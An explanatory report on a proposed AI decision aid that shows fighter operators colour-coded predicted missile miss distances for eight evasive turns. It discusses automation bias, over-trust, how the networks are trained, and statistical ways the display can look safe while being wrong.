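# Showing AI-predicted threat outcomes to military operators: colour-coded displays and the risk of over-trust

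## What the display shows and why people may trust it too much

A military decision aid is software that collects data about a situation and presents it in a form that an operator or commander can act on. It may map threats, sound a warning or rank possible responses. Engineers working on air combat have proposed an aid that estimates how far an incoming missile would miss the aircraft after each available manoeuvre, and shows each estimate as a colour. Such a display could save an operator a lot of work in a short time. But it can be wrong, and decades of research on automated aids suggests that people will often follow it even when it is.

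*Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three hostile aircraft have fired missiles at an unmanned F-16, and its operator does not know where the missiles are. Sensors on the F-16 detected the flash of each ignition, which gives a rough place and time of launch, but a missile can fly without emitting any signal, and the sensors may not be able to track it. On the operator's screen, a ring around the aircraft symbol is green to the south-east, red to the north-west and orange to the north-east. Each colour shows the predicted miss distance, which is the closest any of the missiles would come if the aircraft made an evasive turn in that direction, with zero meaning a hit. As an illustration, the paper suggests green for a miss of 2 kilometres and red for one of 50 metres. The operator picks south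 as the safest direction and turns the aircraft that way.

The predictions come from neural networks, programs that learn patterns from many examples. Researchers at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm trained them on simulated missile attacks.

This kind of fighting is called beyond visual range (BVR) combat. The opponents are too far apart to see each other and depend on sensors. Peter Nilsson, head of advanced programmes at Saab's aeronautics business, likened it to "supersonic chess" in a briefing that Felstead (2025) reported in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*. A missile can be in the air for several minutes, but the operator has to keep several in mind at once, all at uncertain positions. According to Scukins and colleagues, people in that position tend to fix on the most serious threat and lose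 track of the others. The software checks every missile it has data on against every direction.

The safest direction is not always the right one, which is why the paper shows the whole ring and leaves the choice to a person. The lowest-risk choice is often to abandon the mission, and an operator who always took it would achieve nothing. In the three-missile case, an eastward turn is also fairly safe and might keep some of the hostile aircraft in view of the F-16's nose radar.

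### Situation, forecast and recommendation

For the same emergency, an aid could map the launch positions and leave the operator to work out what they mean. It could instead show the ring of predicted outcomes and leave the operator to choose among them, or display a single instruction to turn south. The software that Scukins and colleagues built can produce both the ring and the instruction, because once it has a distance for each of eight compass directions, it only has to pick the direction with the largest.

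According to NASA slides on automation failures, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it performs correctly and greater problems when it does not. The slides link these problems to a loss of situation awareness, which leaves people slow or clumsy in dealing with the failure. The ring's degree of automation is somewhere between that of a map and that of an order. It may be closer to an order than it looks, because an operator who sees one green segment and seven red ones has little left to choose.

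*Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineering body IEEE, uses the 1995 definition by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. Endsley's definition divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. For the F-16's operator, perceiving means knowing that there have been three launches, and roughly where and when. Understanding means recognising that the danger lies mainly to the north-west. Foreseeing means knowing that a turn to the south would leave a wide gap between the aircraft and the nearest missile, and that a turn to the west would not.

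The ring serves the third level. It gives the operator a finished forecast that can be read without going through the other two levels. This makes it useful to someone who is short of time. It also means that the operator can know that south is green without knowing how many missiles are in the air.

The colours leave out much of the predicted information. Each segment shows only the smallest of the predicted distances, so a red segment does not show which missile makes it red, or whether one missile would hit or all three. Scukins and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which US Air Force pilots said they needed to know the who, when and where of friends and dangers, and they describe their method as a step towards meeting that need. The ring alone shows only the direction and degree of danger. The operator has to get the rest from other displays, but has less reason to look at them once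 the ring is there.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on American military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, argues that operators are especially likely to over-trust a system that merges several analytical steps into one recommendation in a fast-moving situation. The memo is mostly about systems that propose targets, and it gives no measurements to support this claim. But the description fits the ring fairly well, because a single green segment combines an estimate of the launch position, an assumption about the type of missile, a learned prediction and a choice of colour scale.

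The same memo warns that decision-support systems shape the options before a person considers them. The ring does this by colouring only eight evasive turns and no other action. Scukins and colleagues include a case in which four missiles come from close range and the entire ring turns red. The operator then has only measures that the software does not model, such as electronic countermeasures, and the display cannot help the operator judge them.

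### Relying on the ring too much or too little

Researchers use several easily confused terms for the ways people misjudge an aid. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other information. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka distinguishes two errors this bias can cause.

A *commission error* happens when a person does something wrong because the aid advised it, either without checking or despite evidence to the contrary. An operator would make one by turning south because the ring is green there, even though a friendly radar aircraft has reported another hostile fighter in that direction. An *omission error* happens when a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Suppose a fourth aircraft has also fired, but the F-16's sensors missed the flash. The ring would look just as it did before. Scukins and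 colleagues promise that their tool will not lose track of any detected threat, but that promise does not cover a launch the sensors missed. The operator makes an omission error if someone reports the launch over the radio and the operator, watching the ring, fails to take it in.

*Complacency* means monitoring the aid, or the data behind it, less closely than the situation requires. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on it and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The F-16's operator is in that position, with a mission to run as well as missiles to avoid. After a dozen correct forecasts, the operator might naturally spend less time on the launch data and more on the mission. This causes harm only if the ring is wrong while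 nobody is checking it.

*Over-trust* means trusting an aid more than its reliability in the situation at hand warrants. The networks behind the ring depend on an assumption about the type of incoming missile, and Scukins and colleagues acknowledge that if the real missile is better than assumed, the predicted miss distances will be too optimistic. So the ring could deserve a lot of trust against a familiar missile and very little against a new one. An operator who is equally confident in both cases over-trusts it against the new one, even if its average record is good. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the aid's actual reliability. An operator with calibrated trust would rely on the ring against the familiar missile and look harder for other evidence when the type was in doubt.

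The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. An operator who once saw a turn marked green end in a narrow escape might ignore the ring from then on and fly by instinct in a direction that it correctly marks red.

Over-trust is hard to measure. The designers expect operators to fly towards orange or red segments for a while when the mission calls for it, and to turn away as the colours get worse, so heading into danger is not necessarily a sign of distrust. Counting how often people choose green is therefore a poor way to tell whether they trust the display too much. Asking them is not enough either. In one of Skitka's experiments, participants underestimated their aid's accuracy, guessing that its directives were right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94, yet on average they still followed about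 four of the six wrong ones.

### Machine advice in the cockpit

The coloured ring is a research proposal. Scukins and colleagues demonstrate it in simulated scenarios and report no trial with human operators. Other forms of machine advice for BVR combat have already been used in flight, some of them on aircraft from the same company.

On 28 May 2025, a Saab Gripen E fighter took off with an AI agent called Centaur running in its ordinary avionics. The German defence company Helsing developed the agent, and the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration funded the work as Project Beyond. According to Saab (2025), Centaur took control of the aircraft during a series of three flights, flew complex manoeuvres in a beyond-visual-range (BVR) setting and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight, on 3 June, it flew against a real Gripen D. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles,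 and disabled the command-and-control data to test how well the agent performed without it. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* noted that a safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary.

Centaur does much more than the ring would. Felstead lists its inputs as the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and tasks from command and control, and its outputs as steering, engaging targets and communicating with other aircraft. The cue to fire, a recommendation that the pilot accepts or rejects, bears most directly on trust. Saab's announcement doesn't mention any display of alternatives alongside the cue, or report how many cues were right or how often the pilot agreed with them.

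The only public hint of how good the agent was comes from *AI on wings*, a set of slides by Nilsson from October 2025. Nilsson answers "who won" with "50/50" for May, and wonders what the result would be after another 150 years' worth of simulated training. The slides do not give the number of engagements. Even a precise win rate would do little to help a pilot decide whether to act on a particular cue, because an agent that wins half its fights can be right or wrong about any one shot.

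AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (November 2026) reported that Saab had also developed its own agents and had been testing them on a Gripen E for around two years. Nilsson told journalists that these agents were ready for operational deployment. The Swedish procurement agency and air force still have to absorb them, which Nilsson thought could take "months, or single digits of years". Saab and Helsing are still developing Centaur as well. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* added that Saab's agents can either support a pilot in the cockpit or fly an unmanned aircraft alongside. In the supporting role, the pilot's judgement of the advice matters most. These statements, including the claim that the agents are ready, come from the manufacturer and not the air force.

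Jennings's *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* places Project Beyond within a wider effort at Saab to reduce pilot workload. That aim is sensible, but busy pilots are also prone to complacency, and an aid that takes over some of their thinking does not necessarily leave them more attention for checking it.

Militaries already use AI decision support outside the cockpit. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe its use by American forces, most recently in Iran, and its expanding use by states in Gaza and Ukraine. They note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover these systems. They say policymakers have given these systems little attention because they presume a human still makes the decision.

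### When the colour is wrong

That presumption is useful only if the human can tell good advice from bad. For the coloured ring, that depends on whether the operator notices when the colour is wrong.

The operator has difficulty checking the ring because they cannot see the missiles, and much of the information they could check it against comes from the same launch estimates used to produce it. Checking was easier for Skitka's participants, who could spot a bad directive by glancing at gauges they knew to be always accurate, but many still followed it. Experience also does little to reveal the display's errors. An operator who turns south and survives learns that south was survivable, but not whether the display was right to show west in red. They may never find out if the missile passed at 300 metres when the display had predicted 2 kilometres.

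On the other hand, beyond-visual-range combat can give an operator minutes to think, rather than the seconds available in many emergencies. The colours also change as the engagement develops. A segment that turns from green to orange for no obvious reason could prompt the operator to look again, provided they have some idea of what the colour should be.

No published experiment appears to have tested over-trust in a coloured miss-distance display. The closest evidence comes from pilots using coloured bands to avoid other aircraft, from people reading colour-coded risks in other fields, and from laboratory and military studies of faulty advice. Hardly any of those people believed a missile was heading for them. That belief could make an operator check the display more carefully, or leave them with no attention to spare for checking it.

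## How a miss distance is predicted for each manoeuvre

To colour one segment of the ring, the software estimates how close the nearest missile would come if the aircraft turned in that direction. Scukins and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced the coloured ring, ran flight simulations beforehand and trained neural networks on the results. In flight, the networks estimate these distances from the current situation, so the software doesn't have to simulate every missile and every direction during the engagement.

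In 2021, two of the team, Edvards Scukins and Petter Ögren, used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find the best manoeuvre for evading a single missile and the miss distance it would give. This approach does not work with two missiles, because the best escape from one may lead straight towards the other. Working out the best manoeuvre in advance for every combination of missiles is also impractical, because there are so many combinations. The 2024 method instead predicts how each manoeuvre on a short fixed list would end.

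### Learning from simulated attacks

The list has eight evasive turns, one for each of the main compass directions. All eight include a descent, which speeds up the aircraft and increases the drag on the missile. The method would work just as well with other manoeuvres if users thought them more relevant.

Ten numbers describe the situation to the networks, five for the aircraft and five for the estimated launch:

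| Aircraft | Launch |
|---|---|
| Altitude | Altitude of the firing position |
| Speed | Speed at launch |
| Heading | Angle to the firing position |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | Distance to the firing position |
| Roll (wings level or banked) | Time since launch |

The networks' inputs do not include the missile's present position, because the operator usually does not know it. The networks must instead rely on the launch data and the time since launch. The assumed missile type therefore matters a great deal, because someone who knows that a missile left a certain place 40 seconds ago can tell little about the danger without also knowing how fast it flies and how it steers.

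In the simulations it steers by *proportional navigation*, a common guidance law. Picture a straight line from the missile to the aircraft. If the line keeps pointing the same way while it gets shorter, the two are going to collide. If it rotates, the missile has to turn, and the law sets how hard:

a = N × V × ω

Here a is the missile's sideways acceleration, V is the speed at which the gap is closing, ω is the rate at which the line rotates, and N is a constant that sets how strongly the missile reacts. The simulated missile also climbs in mid-flight to reduce drag. Scukins and colleagues think it reasonable to treat the type of missile as known, because militaries work hard to analyse each other's missiles and most of these follow some form of the same law.

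The team simulated the aircraft in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, using an F-16 model that draws on NASA wind tunnel measurements. Much of the earlier research on missile evasion used far simpler aircraft models, which need less computing power and are easier to analyse mathematically. The team argues that these simpler models are not accurate enough to estimate the risk to a real aircraft.

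In each simulated engagement, the F-16 starts at an altitude between 6 and 10 kilometres, on any heading, and an opponent 40 to 80 kilometres away fires one missile at it. The F-16 flies one of the eight manoeuvres, and the program records the ten numbers at every time step. The run ends when the missile hits, misses or becomes too slow to intercept the F-16. The program then labels every recorded step with the outcome. If the missile missed by 1.8 kilometres, for example, every step in that run is labelled 1.8.

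Labelling every step lets the ring keep updating during an engagement, because the networks learn from states partway through the missile's flight as well as at launch. The team simulated 50,000 engagements for each manoeuvre and recorded about 5.5 million states from each set. The records from each engagement, about 110 on average, all have the same label, so each network learned from 50,000 outcomes and its data are less varied than 5.5 million independent records would be.

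### Eight small networks

Each manoeuvre has its own network, which takes in the ten numbers and outputs the predicted miss distance. Between input and output are four layers of 128, 256, 256 and 64 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a curve called tanh, which squeezes it to a value between −1 and 1. Without these curves, the network could only add and scale its inputs, so it could not capture how the effect of a turn changes with air density and speed. Each network has about 117,000 adjustable numbers, which is very few by current standards.

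Training adjusts those numbers until the predictions come close to the labels. The measure of how far off they are is the squared error:

E = Σ (predicted distance − simulated distance)²

The training program computed this for 64 records at a time, changed every weight slightly to reduce the error, and moved on to the next 64. It went through all the data 400 times.

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so an error of 2 kilometres counts four times as much as an error of 1 kilometre. But the measure weights overestimates and underestimates equally, and their consequences for the operator are very different. Predicting a miss distance of 2 kilometres for a manoeuvre that ends in a hit could lead to the loss of the aircraft, whereas predicting zero for a manoeuvre that would have ended 2 kilometres clear leads to a detour at most.

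### Combining several missiles

The networks learned from engagements with one missile. To deal with several, the software asks each network about each missile separately and keeps the worst answer. If f(m, j) is the predicted miss distance for manoeuvre m against missile j, the distance that sets the colour for that manoeuvre is

D(m) = the smallest f(m, j) over all missiles j

and the safest manoeuvre is the one with the largest D(m).

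The rule makes sense because the aircraft flies a single path against all the missiles. If the predictions were perfect, the smallest would be the closest that any missile came. The rule assumes that each missile flies as it would alone, since each training engagement had only one missile. It also takes little computation. Each additional missile adds eight predictions, one for each manoeuvre, so three missiles need 24 and six need 48.

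The following example uses invented numbers and, to keep it short, only four directions. Distances are in kilometres. The colour scale, also invented, is green for 2 kilometres or more, red for less than 0.5, and orange in between. Setting those limits is a separate decision that does not involve the networks.

| Direction | Missile A | Missile B | Missile C | Smallest | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
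| North | 0 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0 | Red |
| East | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | Orange |
| South | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Green |
| West | 5.4 | 4.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Red |

South is the safest direction, although it is not the best one against any single missile. An operator focused on missile A would want to go west, where A misses by 5.4 kilometres. A program that averaged the three miss distances would also select west, which has the highest average of the four directions. But missile C would then pass within 50 metres. Comparing the directions by their smallest miss distance avoids this mistake.

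The example so far treats the launch data as exact, but they never are, so Scukins and colleagues also tried a version that allows for measurement error. They assumed typical errors of 100 metres in the distance to the firing position, 100 metres in its altitude, 0.1 degrees in its direction, 1 second in the launch time and 5 metres per second in the launch speed. The software draws many possible launches from within this uncertainty and runs each through the networks, which gives a spread of miss distances for each direction.

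The designer can then colour each segment by the average of its spread or by a more cautious figure, such as the paper's example of a miss distance that is 90 per cent certain to exceed 5 kilometres. In the invented case, south might average 2.3 kilometres but have a 90 per cent chance of exceeding only 1.7. Switching from the average to the cautious figure would then turn the segment from green to orange, even though the threat had not changed. The percentage accounts for errors in measuring the launch, but not for errors in the networks or in the assumed type of missile.

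### Three, four and six missiles

The team demonstrated the method in three simulated scenarios. In the three-missile case, where the F-16 turned south, they plotted how the predictions for all eight directions changed over time. The prediction for south stayed roughly constant while the aircraft flew south, as it should, because a forecast of how a manoeuvre will end should not change while the aircraft is carrying it out. But a prediction can stay constant and still be wrong, so this tests only consistency.

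In the four-missile case, hostile aircraft approached from the north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west and fired from much closer. All eight networks predicted a hit, the whole ring was red, and one of the missiles did hit the F-16, 34 seconds after launch. In such a case, the display can show the operator early on that turning will not help, so that the operator can try something else, such as firing all the remaining weapons before losing the aircraft.

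In the six-missile case, six aircraft surrounded the F-16 from so far away that a missile could reach it only if the F-16 flew towards that missile. The paper notes that the obvious tactic would be to circle on the spot. In the demonstration, the F-16 flew north for 50 kilometres, by which time only the northern segment had become dangerous. It then turned south and later south-west, and evaded all six missiles. The networks were overconfident at first because their training included no launches from so far away.

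The software took 0.178 seconds to produce the ring for six missiles on an ordinary desktop processor. That would allow more than five updates a second, which is plenty when a missile may be in the air for minutes.

Each scenario is a constructed example with a single outcome. The scenarios show what an operator would see, but they do not give a survival rate. To measure one, the team would have had to run the software through many varied engagements with several missiles and count how often the aircraft survived when it flew in the direction marked as safest.

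### Why the display shows every direction

One reason to display the ring, rather than only name the safest direction, is that the ring distinguishes a predicted miss of 5 kilometres from a certain hit. An instruction to turn south would look the same in both cases. The software picks the direction with the largest of eight predicted miss distances, so it would have recommended a direction even in the four-missile case, when all eight were zero.

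Scukins and colleagues stress that the mission may favour a riskier course. The software cannot account for this because none of its ten inputs describes the mission.

Earlier research connected with Saab shows that the "best" option easily changes once something besides survival counts. *Comparing Air Mission Routes from a Combat Survival Perspective* (Erlandsson and Niklasson, 2013) models an aircraft flying past air defences on the ground. At any moment the aircraft is in one of five states: undetected, detected, tracked, engaged or hit. The rate of each possible move between states depends on whether the aircraft is outside the enemy's coverage, within range of a sensor or within range of a weapon. An aircraft cannot leave the "hit" state, and the *survivability* of a route is the probability that the aircraft is not in that state at the end.

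Erlandsson and Niklasson compared two routes, using rates chosen only for illustration. Route 1 was slightly better on survival alone, at 96.0 per cent against 95.6 for Route 2. Route 2 spent less time within range of the weapons, but the defenders were more likely to be tracking the aircraft already when it got there. They then scored the routes on two risks together, giving nine-tenths of the weight to getting hit and one-tenth to getting tracked. Route 2 had the lower total risk score, 13.0 against 13.5. Someone has to decide how much weight tracking should get, and that depends on the mission and on whether there is a pilot on board.

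A flight test in late 2025 instead left the pilot out of the choice. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reported that an AI agent on an X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments, responded to a simulated missile warning by flying the evasive manoeuvre itself. OJ Sanchez, who runs Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works research arm, said "the pilot didn't have to do anything". Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says that students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School helped to design, test and evaluate the agents. An aircraft that reacts this way doesn't need to show the pilot a ring. But the pilot can no longer choose to accept more risk for the sake of the mission, so the designers have to decide in advance how to weigh the two.

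### Where the method comes from

The idea of judging each action by its predicted outcome is older than the neural networks. Tina Erlandsson's 2011 thesis, *Situation analysis for fighter aircraft combat survivability*, concluded that a decision aid for fighter pilots should evaluate actions by their effect on survival, so that the pilot can avoid dangerous ones. Erlandsson estimated the probability of surviving threats on the ground, while the ring estimates a distance from missiles in the air. A survival probability is closer to what the pilot needs to know, but calculating it requires believable rates for every sensor and weapon, and Erlandsson and Niklasson named this as an unsolved problem. A simulation produces the distance directly, but the operator has to judge what it means for survival.

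Erlandsson also studied uncertainty about the threats' positions and abilities. When this was large, the estimates of survivability could fall into separate clusters. An aircraft might be almost safe if a launcher stood in one place but in serious danger if it stood in another, and the average would describe neither case. The average used to colour a segment of the ring could have the same problem.

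An aid from 2023 dealt only with the use of the afterburner, which gives a fighter extra thrust. The ring followed in 2024, with funding from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. Vinnova's *Artificial Wingman and Co-pilot 2* (2024) describes a 900,000-kronor project that ran at Saab from September 2023 to August 2024. The project began as a study of fully autonomous systems, but the team switched to decision support because it can serve both pilots and autonomous aircraft.

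The work became part of Scukins's doctoral thesis at KTH, *Data-Driven Methods for Enhanced Situation Awareness in Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2025), which Scukins was due to defend on 28 March 2025. According to the abstract, the approach extends to any number of enemy and friendly units and should benefit aircraft with and without a pilot on board. A pilot would have to divide attention between the display and flying the aircraft.

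### What nobody has tested

The 2024 paper reports no trial with human operators, and the pilot interviews it cites date from 1993. The interviews can support the choice of what to display, but not a claim about how people would use this display.

According to the project report, fighter pilots at Saab gave positive feedback on the team's "ideas and results", and Saab was considering putting the concept into its development environment. The project members wrote this account themselves, and Vinnova's editors did not review it. It does not state how many pilots there were, what they saw or whether any of them used the display on a task. Positive feedback also would not show whether pilots trusted the display too much, since people who over-trust an aid would presumably approve of it too.

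No published test of the ring with human operators appears to have followed, and most related work has not reached that stage either. *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2021), from a Brazilian group, describes an aid that uses simulated data to help pilots decide when to engage a particular enemy aircraft. Dantas, Costa and colleagues then designed a cockpit display, described in *PoKER* (2025), that shows the estimated probability that a missile launched by the pilot would destroy its target. They, too, left simulations with a human operator to future work.

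Pilots have tested other kinds of aid. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots, with an average of 933 flight hours, rated three language models' answers to five questions about tactics. They did this without time pressure, and had no missile to avoid or decision to make. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) is more relevant to trust. It explores ways to influence how much pilots trust an autopilot that manoeuvres a fighter for them, and how they divide their attention between watching it and doing their other work. Those pilots supervise a machine that has already chosen the manoeuvre, whereas the ring's operator has to choose one.

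## How the prediction can be wrong while looking safe

A predicted miss distance depends on an assumed missile, a set of simulated engagements, measurements of the launch and a rule for combining several threats. An error in any of these can make the display show a dangerous direction as green. Some errors come from bad information about the enemy, but others come from the arithmetic and would remain even if that information were perfect.

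### A better missile than expected

If the real missile flies further or turns harder than the one assumed in training, the predicted miss distances will be too large.

A mistake of this kind may have led to the loss of an Indian fighter on 7 May 2025. Shah and Patel (2025), in *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear*, reported that Indian Rafale pilots thought they were out of reach of Pakistan's Chinese-made PL-15 missiles because, according to two Indian officials, they believed the range was only about 150 kilometres. The missile that hit one Rafale came from about 200 kilometres away by the Pakistani account, and from even further by the Indian one. India has not acknowledged the loss, but the head of the French air force said he had seen evidence of it. The 150-kilometre figure was the one widely cited for the missile's export version. The International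 Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, gives that version a range of 190 kilometres in its 2026 survey, according to The Wire's *Long Range Export Version of Chinese Missile*.

Nothing suggests that the pilots had a display like the coloured ring. A ring based on a missile range of 150 kilometres would presumably have been green all the way round. It would also have looked consistent, because all eight networks would have made the same mistake.

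The ranking of the directions might still be correct despite such an error, since turning away from a missile is usually better than turning towards it. But the colours would be wrong, because they depend on the distances themselves. An operator who only wanted the best direction might still get it, but one who took green to mean that the mission could safely continue would be in danger.

A designer can treat the missile's abilities as uncertain too. In *Probabilistic Weapon Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer*, Stagg, Peterson and Weintraub (2025) calculated the regions an aircraft should avoid when its pursuer's range, speed, turning ability, position and heading are all uncertain. Scukins and colleagues vary only the launch measurements. But even with the wider method, someone has to specify how uncertain the missile's range is. If an analyst had entered 150 kilometres, give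 or take 10, the calculation would have given almost no probability to a hit from 200 kilometres.

It is also easy to overlook that the ring covers only missiles already in the air. In the six-missile scenario, Scukins and colleagues note that circling on the spot would work if the hostile aircraft did not come closer and fire again. A green segment is safe only under the same condition.

### Launches outside the training data

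The networks were trained on simulated launches from 40 to 80 kilometres away, and they were overconfident in the six-missile scenario, where the launches were further off. In the training data, the shooter was also always between 9 and 11 kilometres up, and the F-16 always began with its wings level, at 300 to 365 metres per second. A missile launched from an altitude of 3 kilometres is therefore outside the training data, even if it comes from 60 kilometres away.

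A network's prediction for such an input is hard to foresee, but Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a common pattern across eight image and text datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended to drift towards a constant, often close to the best single prediction that ignores the input. For a network trained on squared error, that prediction is the average of the training labels.

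If the ring's network behaved this way and the average miss distance in the simulations of a southward turn were 3 kilometres, the southern segment could drift towards green for any sufficiently strange launch, even if the turn were dangerous. The evidence from Kang and colleagues applies only loosely to the ring, because they studied networks with far more than the ring's ten inputs and their theory assumes a different activation curve from its tanh. Tanh has a similar problem, because the curve flattens out at −1 and 1. As an input grows, the prediction eventually stops changing, at a level that nobody has checked.

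Kang and colleagues also suggest a way to make the drift useful. They trained image classifiers to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining is the best choice when the image isn't used, so the classifiers drift towards abstaining on unfamiliar images. A ring designed this way would drift towards "no estimate" instead of an average distance.

Inputs unlike the training data may also be more common than the distance limits suggest. Scukins and colleagues describe training runs that each began at launch, with the F-16 flying the same manoeuvre until the end. The data for the northern network therefore contain no aircraft that flew south for 40 seconds and then turned north, but the northern segment has to predict this case when the operator is already flying south. The same problem arises when an operator continues the mission for a while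 before turning away, as the designers expect. Each of the ten inputs may be within its usual range even though the combination is new.

The published consistency check does not cover this, because it followed the southern prediction while the aircraft flew south, which is the only direction where the training data match the flight.

### What 90 per cent certainty covers

The method handles sensor error more explicitly than other sources of uncertainty. For a southward turn, the software might run 1,000 possible versions of the launch through the network and sort the predicted miss distances from smallest to largest. If the 100th is 5 kilometres, about 900 are larger, so the display can show 90 per cent certainty that the miss distance will exceed 5 kilometres.

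That percentage accounts only for errors in measuring the launch, which are assumed to be small. At 60 kilometres, an error of 0.1 degrees in direction shifts the firing position sideways by about 105 metres. By comparison, the Indian pilots reportedly misjudged the missile's range by around 50 kilometres. If the network is wrong about the missile, all 1,000 runs will be wrong, and their results may still agree closely.

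The rule is harder to apply to several missiles. If each of three missiles has a 90 per cent chance of missing by more than 5 kilometres, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss by more than that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. To keep the chance at 90 per cent for all three together, the software has to find the closest missile in each of the 1,000 versions before sorting the results.

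### An average that hides a hit

Three further errors follow from the method's statistics. Scukins and colleagues do not report measuring any of them, and the illustrative numbers here are invented.

Suppose that a designer takes the warning about missile types seriously and adds a second, better missile to the simulations. None of the ten inputs identifies the missile, so the network cannot tell which one it faces. In a certain situation, the better missile hits and the ordinary one misses by 5 kilometres. If 40 per cent of the simulated missiles are of the better type, the average squared error for a predicted distance d is

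E(d) = 0.4 × (d − 0)² + 0.6 × (d − 5)²

If a missile has a 40 per cent chance of hitting an aircraft and a 60 per cent chance of missing it by 5 kilometres, predicting a hit gives an average squared error of 15, and predicting a 5-kilometre miss gives 10. The lowest possible error is 6, from a prediction of 3 kilometres. Training therefore pushes the network towards 3 kilometres, the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes, although the missile never passes at that distance. On a scale where green starts at 2 kilometres, the segment turns green despite the 40 per cent chance of a hit.

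Sampling the launch data does not help here, because the network has already averaged the two outcomes. It returns about 3 kilometres for every sampled version of the launch, so the cautious 90 per cent figure is also about 3 kilometres.

This problem arises only when the inputs do not determine the outcome. In the published training data they may nearly determine it, because the missile type was assumed and the recorded launch data were exact, but in flight they do not. *BVR Gym* (2024), which describes a simulator for this kind of combat, notes that the target usually does not know where the missile is, because the missile is too small for radar to detect at long range. Two aircraft can reach the same point at the same time by different routes, with the missile in a different place in each case, and the ten inputs would not distinguish the two cases.

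Some simulations include chance. Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Machine Learning for Effective Missile Launch*, ran each of 240 air combat set-ups 30 times with different random numbers. The numbers affected the simulated pilots' delays and whether a missile that came within 10 metres destroyed its target, which it did 90 per cent of the time. A network trained on miss distances from such data would learn their averages over the repeated runs.

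A milder form of the problem can occur even when the inputs determine the outcome. Suppose every launch from under 60 kilometres away hits, and so is labelled zero, while every launch from further away misses by at least 4 kilometres. A network built from smooth curves will tend to turn that sudden jump into a gradual rise. At 59 kilometres it might predict a miss of 1 kilometre, and the display would colour the segment orange when it should be red.

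A model can be accurate overall and still fail to predict most hits. In the 2022 simulations, only 12 per cent of the shots destroyed their target, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 88 per cent of the time. The most accurate model was right 89.5 per cent of the time, but it identified only 26 per cent of the successful shots. Dantas and colleagues built these models for the pilot who fires. For the pilot under attack, the same model would have marked about three-quarters of the deadly shots as safe.

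After the training data was rebalanced to make hits less rare, one neural network identified 81 per cent of the successful shots, but only 27 per cent of the shots it predicted would succeed did so. A defender might well accept that many false alarms, at least until the operator started to ignore them.

The ring's designers could make a similar trade by training the networks to predict a low percentile instead of the average. In the two-missile example, 40 per cent of the outcomes are hits, so the tenth percentile is zero and the segment would be red.

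### Several missiles, one colour

The rule for combining predictions for several missiles takes the smallest predicted distance. This works if each prediction is exact, but overestimates the distance if each prediction is an average over uncertain outcomes.

Suppose each of three missiles has a 20 per cent chance of hitting the aircraft during a southward turn and otherwise misses by 5 kilometres. The average miss distance for each missile is 4 kilometres, so the software compares three identical averages and shows 4 kilometres. But the aircraft escapes only if all three miss, and if their outcomes are independent, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

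| Missiles | Distance shown (km) | True average of the closest approach (km) | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 49% |
| 6 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 74% |

The segment is the same green in every row. In general, the smallest of several averages is always at least as large as the average of the smallest:

min(average of A, average of B, …) ≥ average of min(A, B, …)

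This is because different missiles come closest on different occasions. The left side uses the same missile every time, while the right side uses whichever one is closest each time.

The gap shrinks when the missiles tend to hit or miss together. If all six are the same unknown type, and that type either always hits or always misses, six are no more dangerous than one, so the two sides are equal. Real cases probably fall in between. The gap matters because the ring is mainly for handling several missiles, and the operator is least able to check its answer when there are many.

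### The greenest of eight segments

Choosing the option with the highest estimate creates another bias. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and usually both play a part. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, reproduced on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

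The bias grows with the number of options. If all eight turns are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the best-looking turn appears better than it is by about 1.42 standard deviations on average, based on a table from the University of Washington.

Suppose the miss distance would actually be 1.5 kilometres in every direction, and the networks' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 kilometres. A perfect display would be orange all round. But the largest miss distance shown on the display would average 2.2 kilometres, and about three times in four at least one segment would exceed 2 kilometres and appear green. An operator looking for a safe direction would naturally turn towards it.

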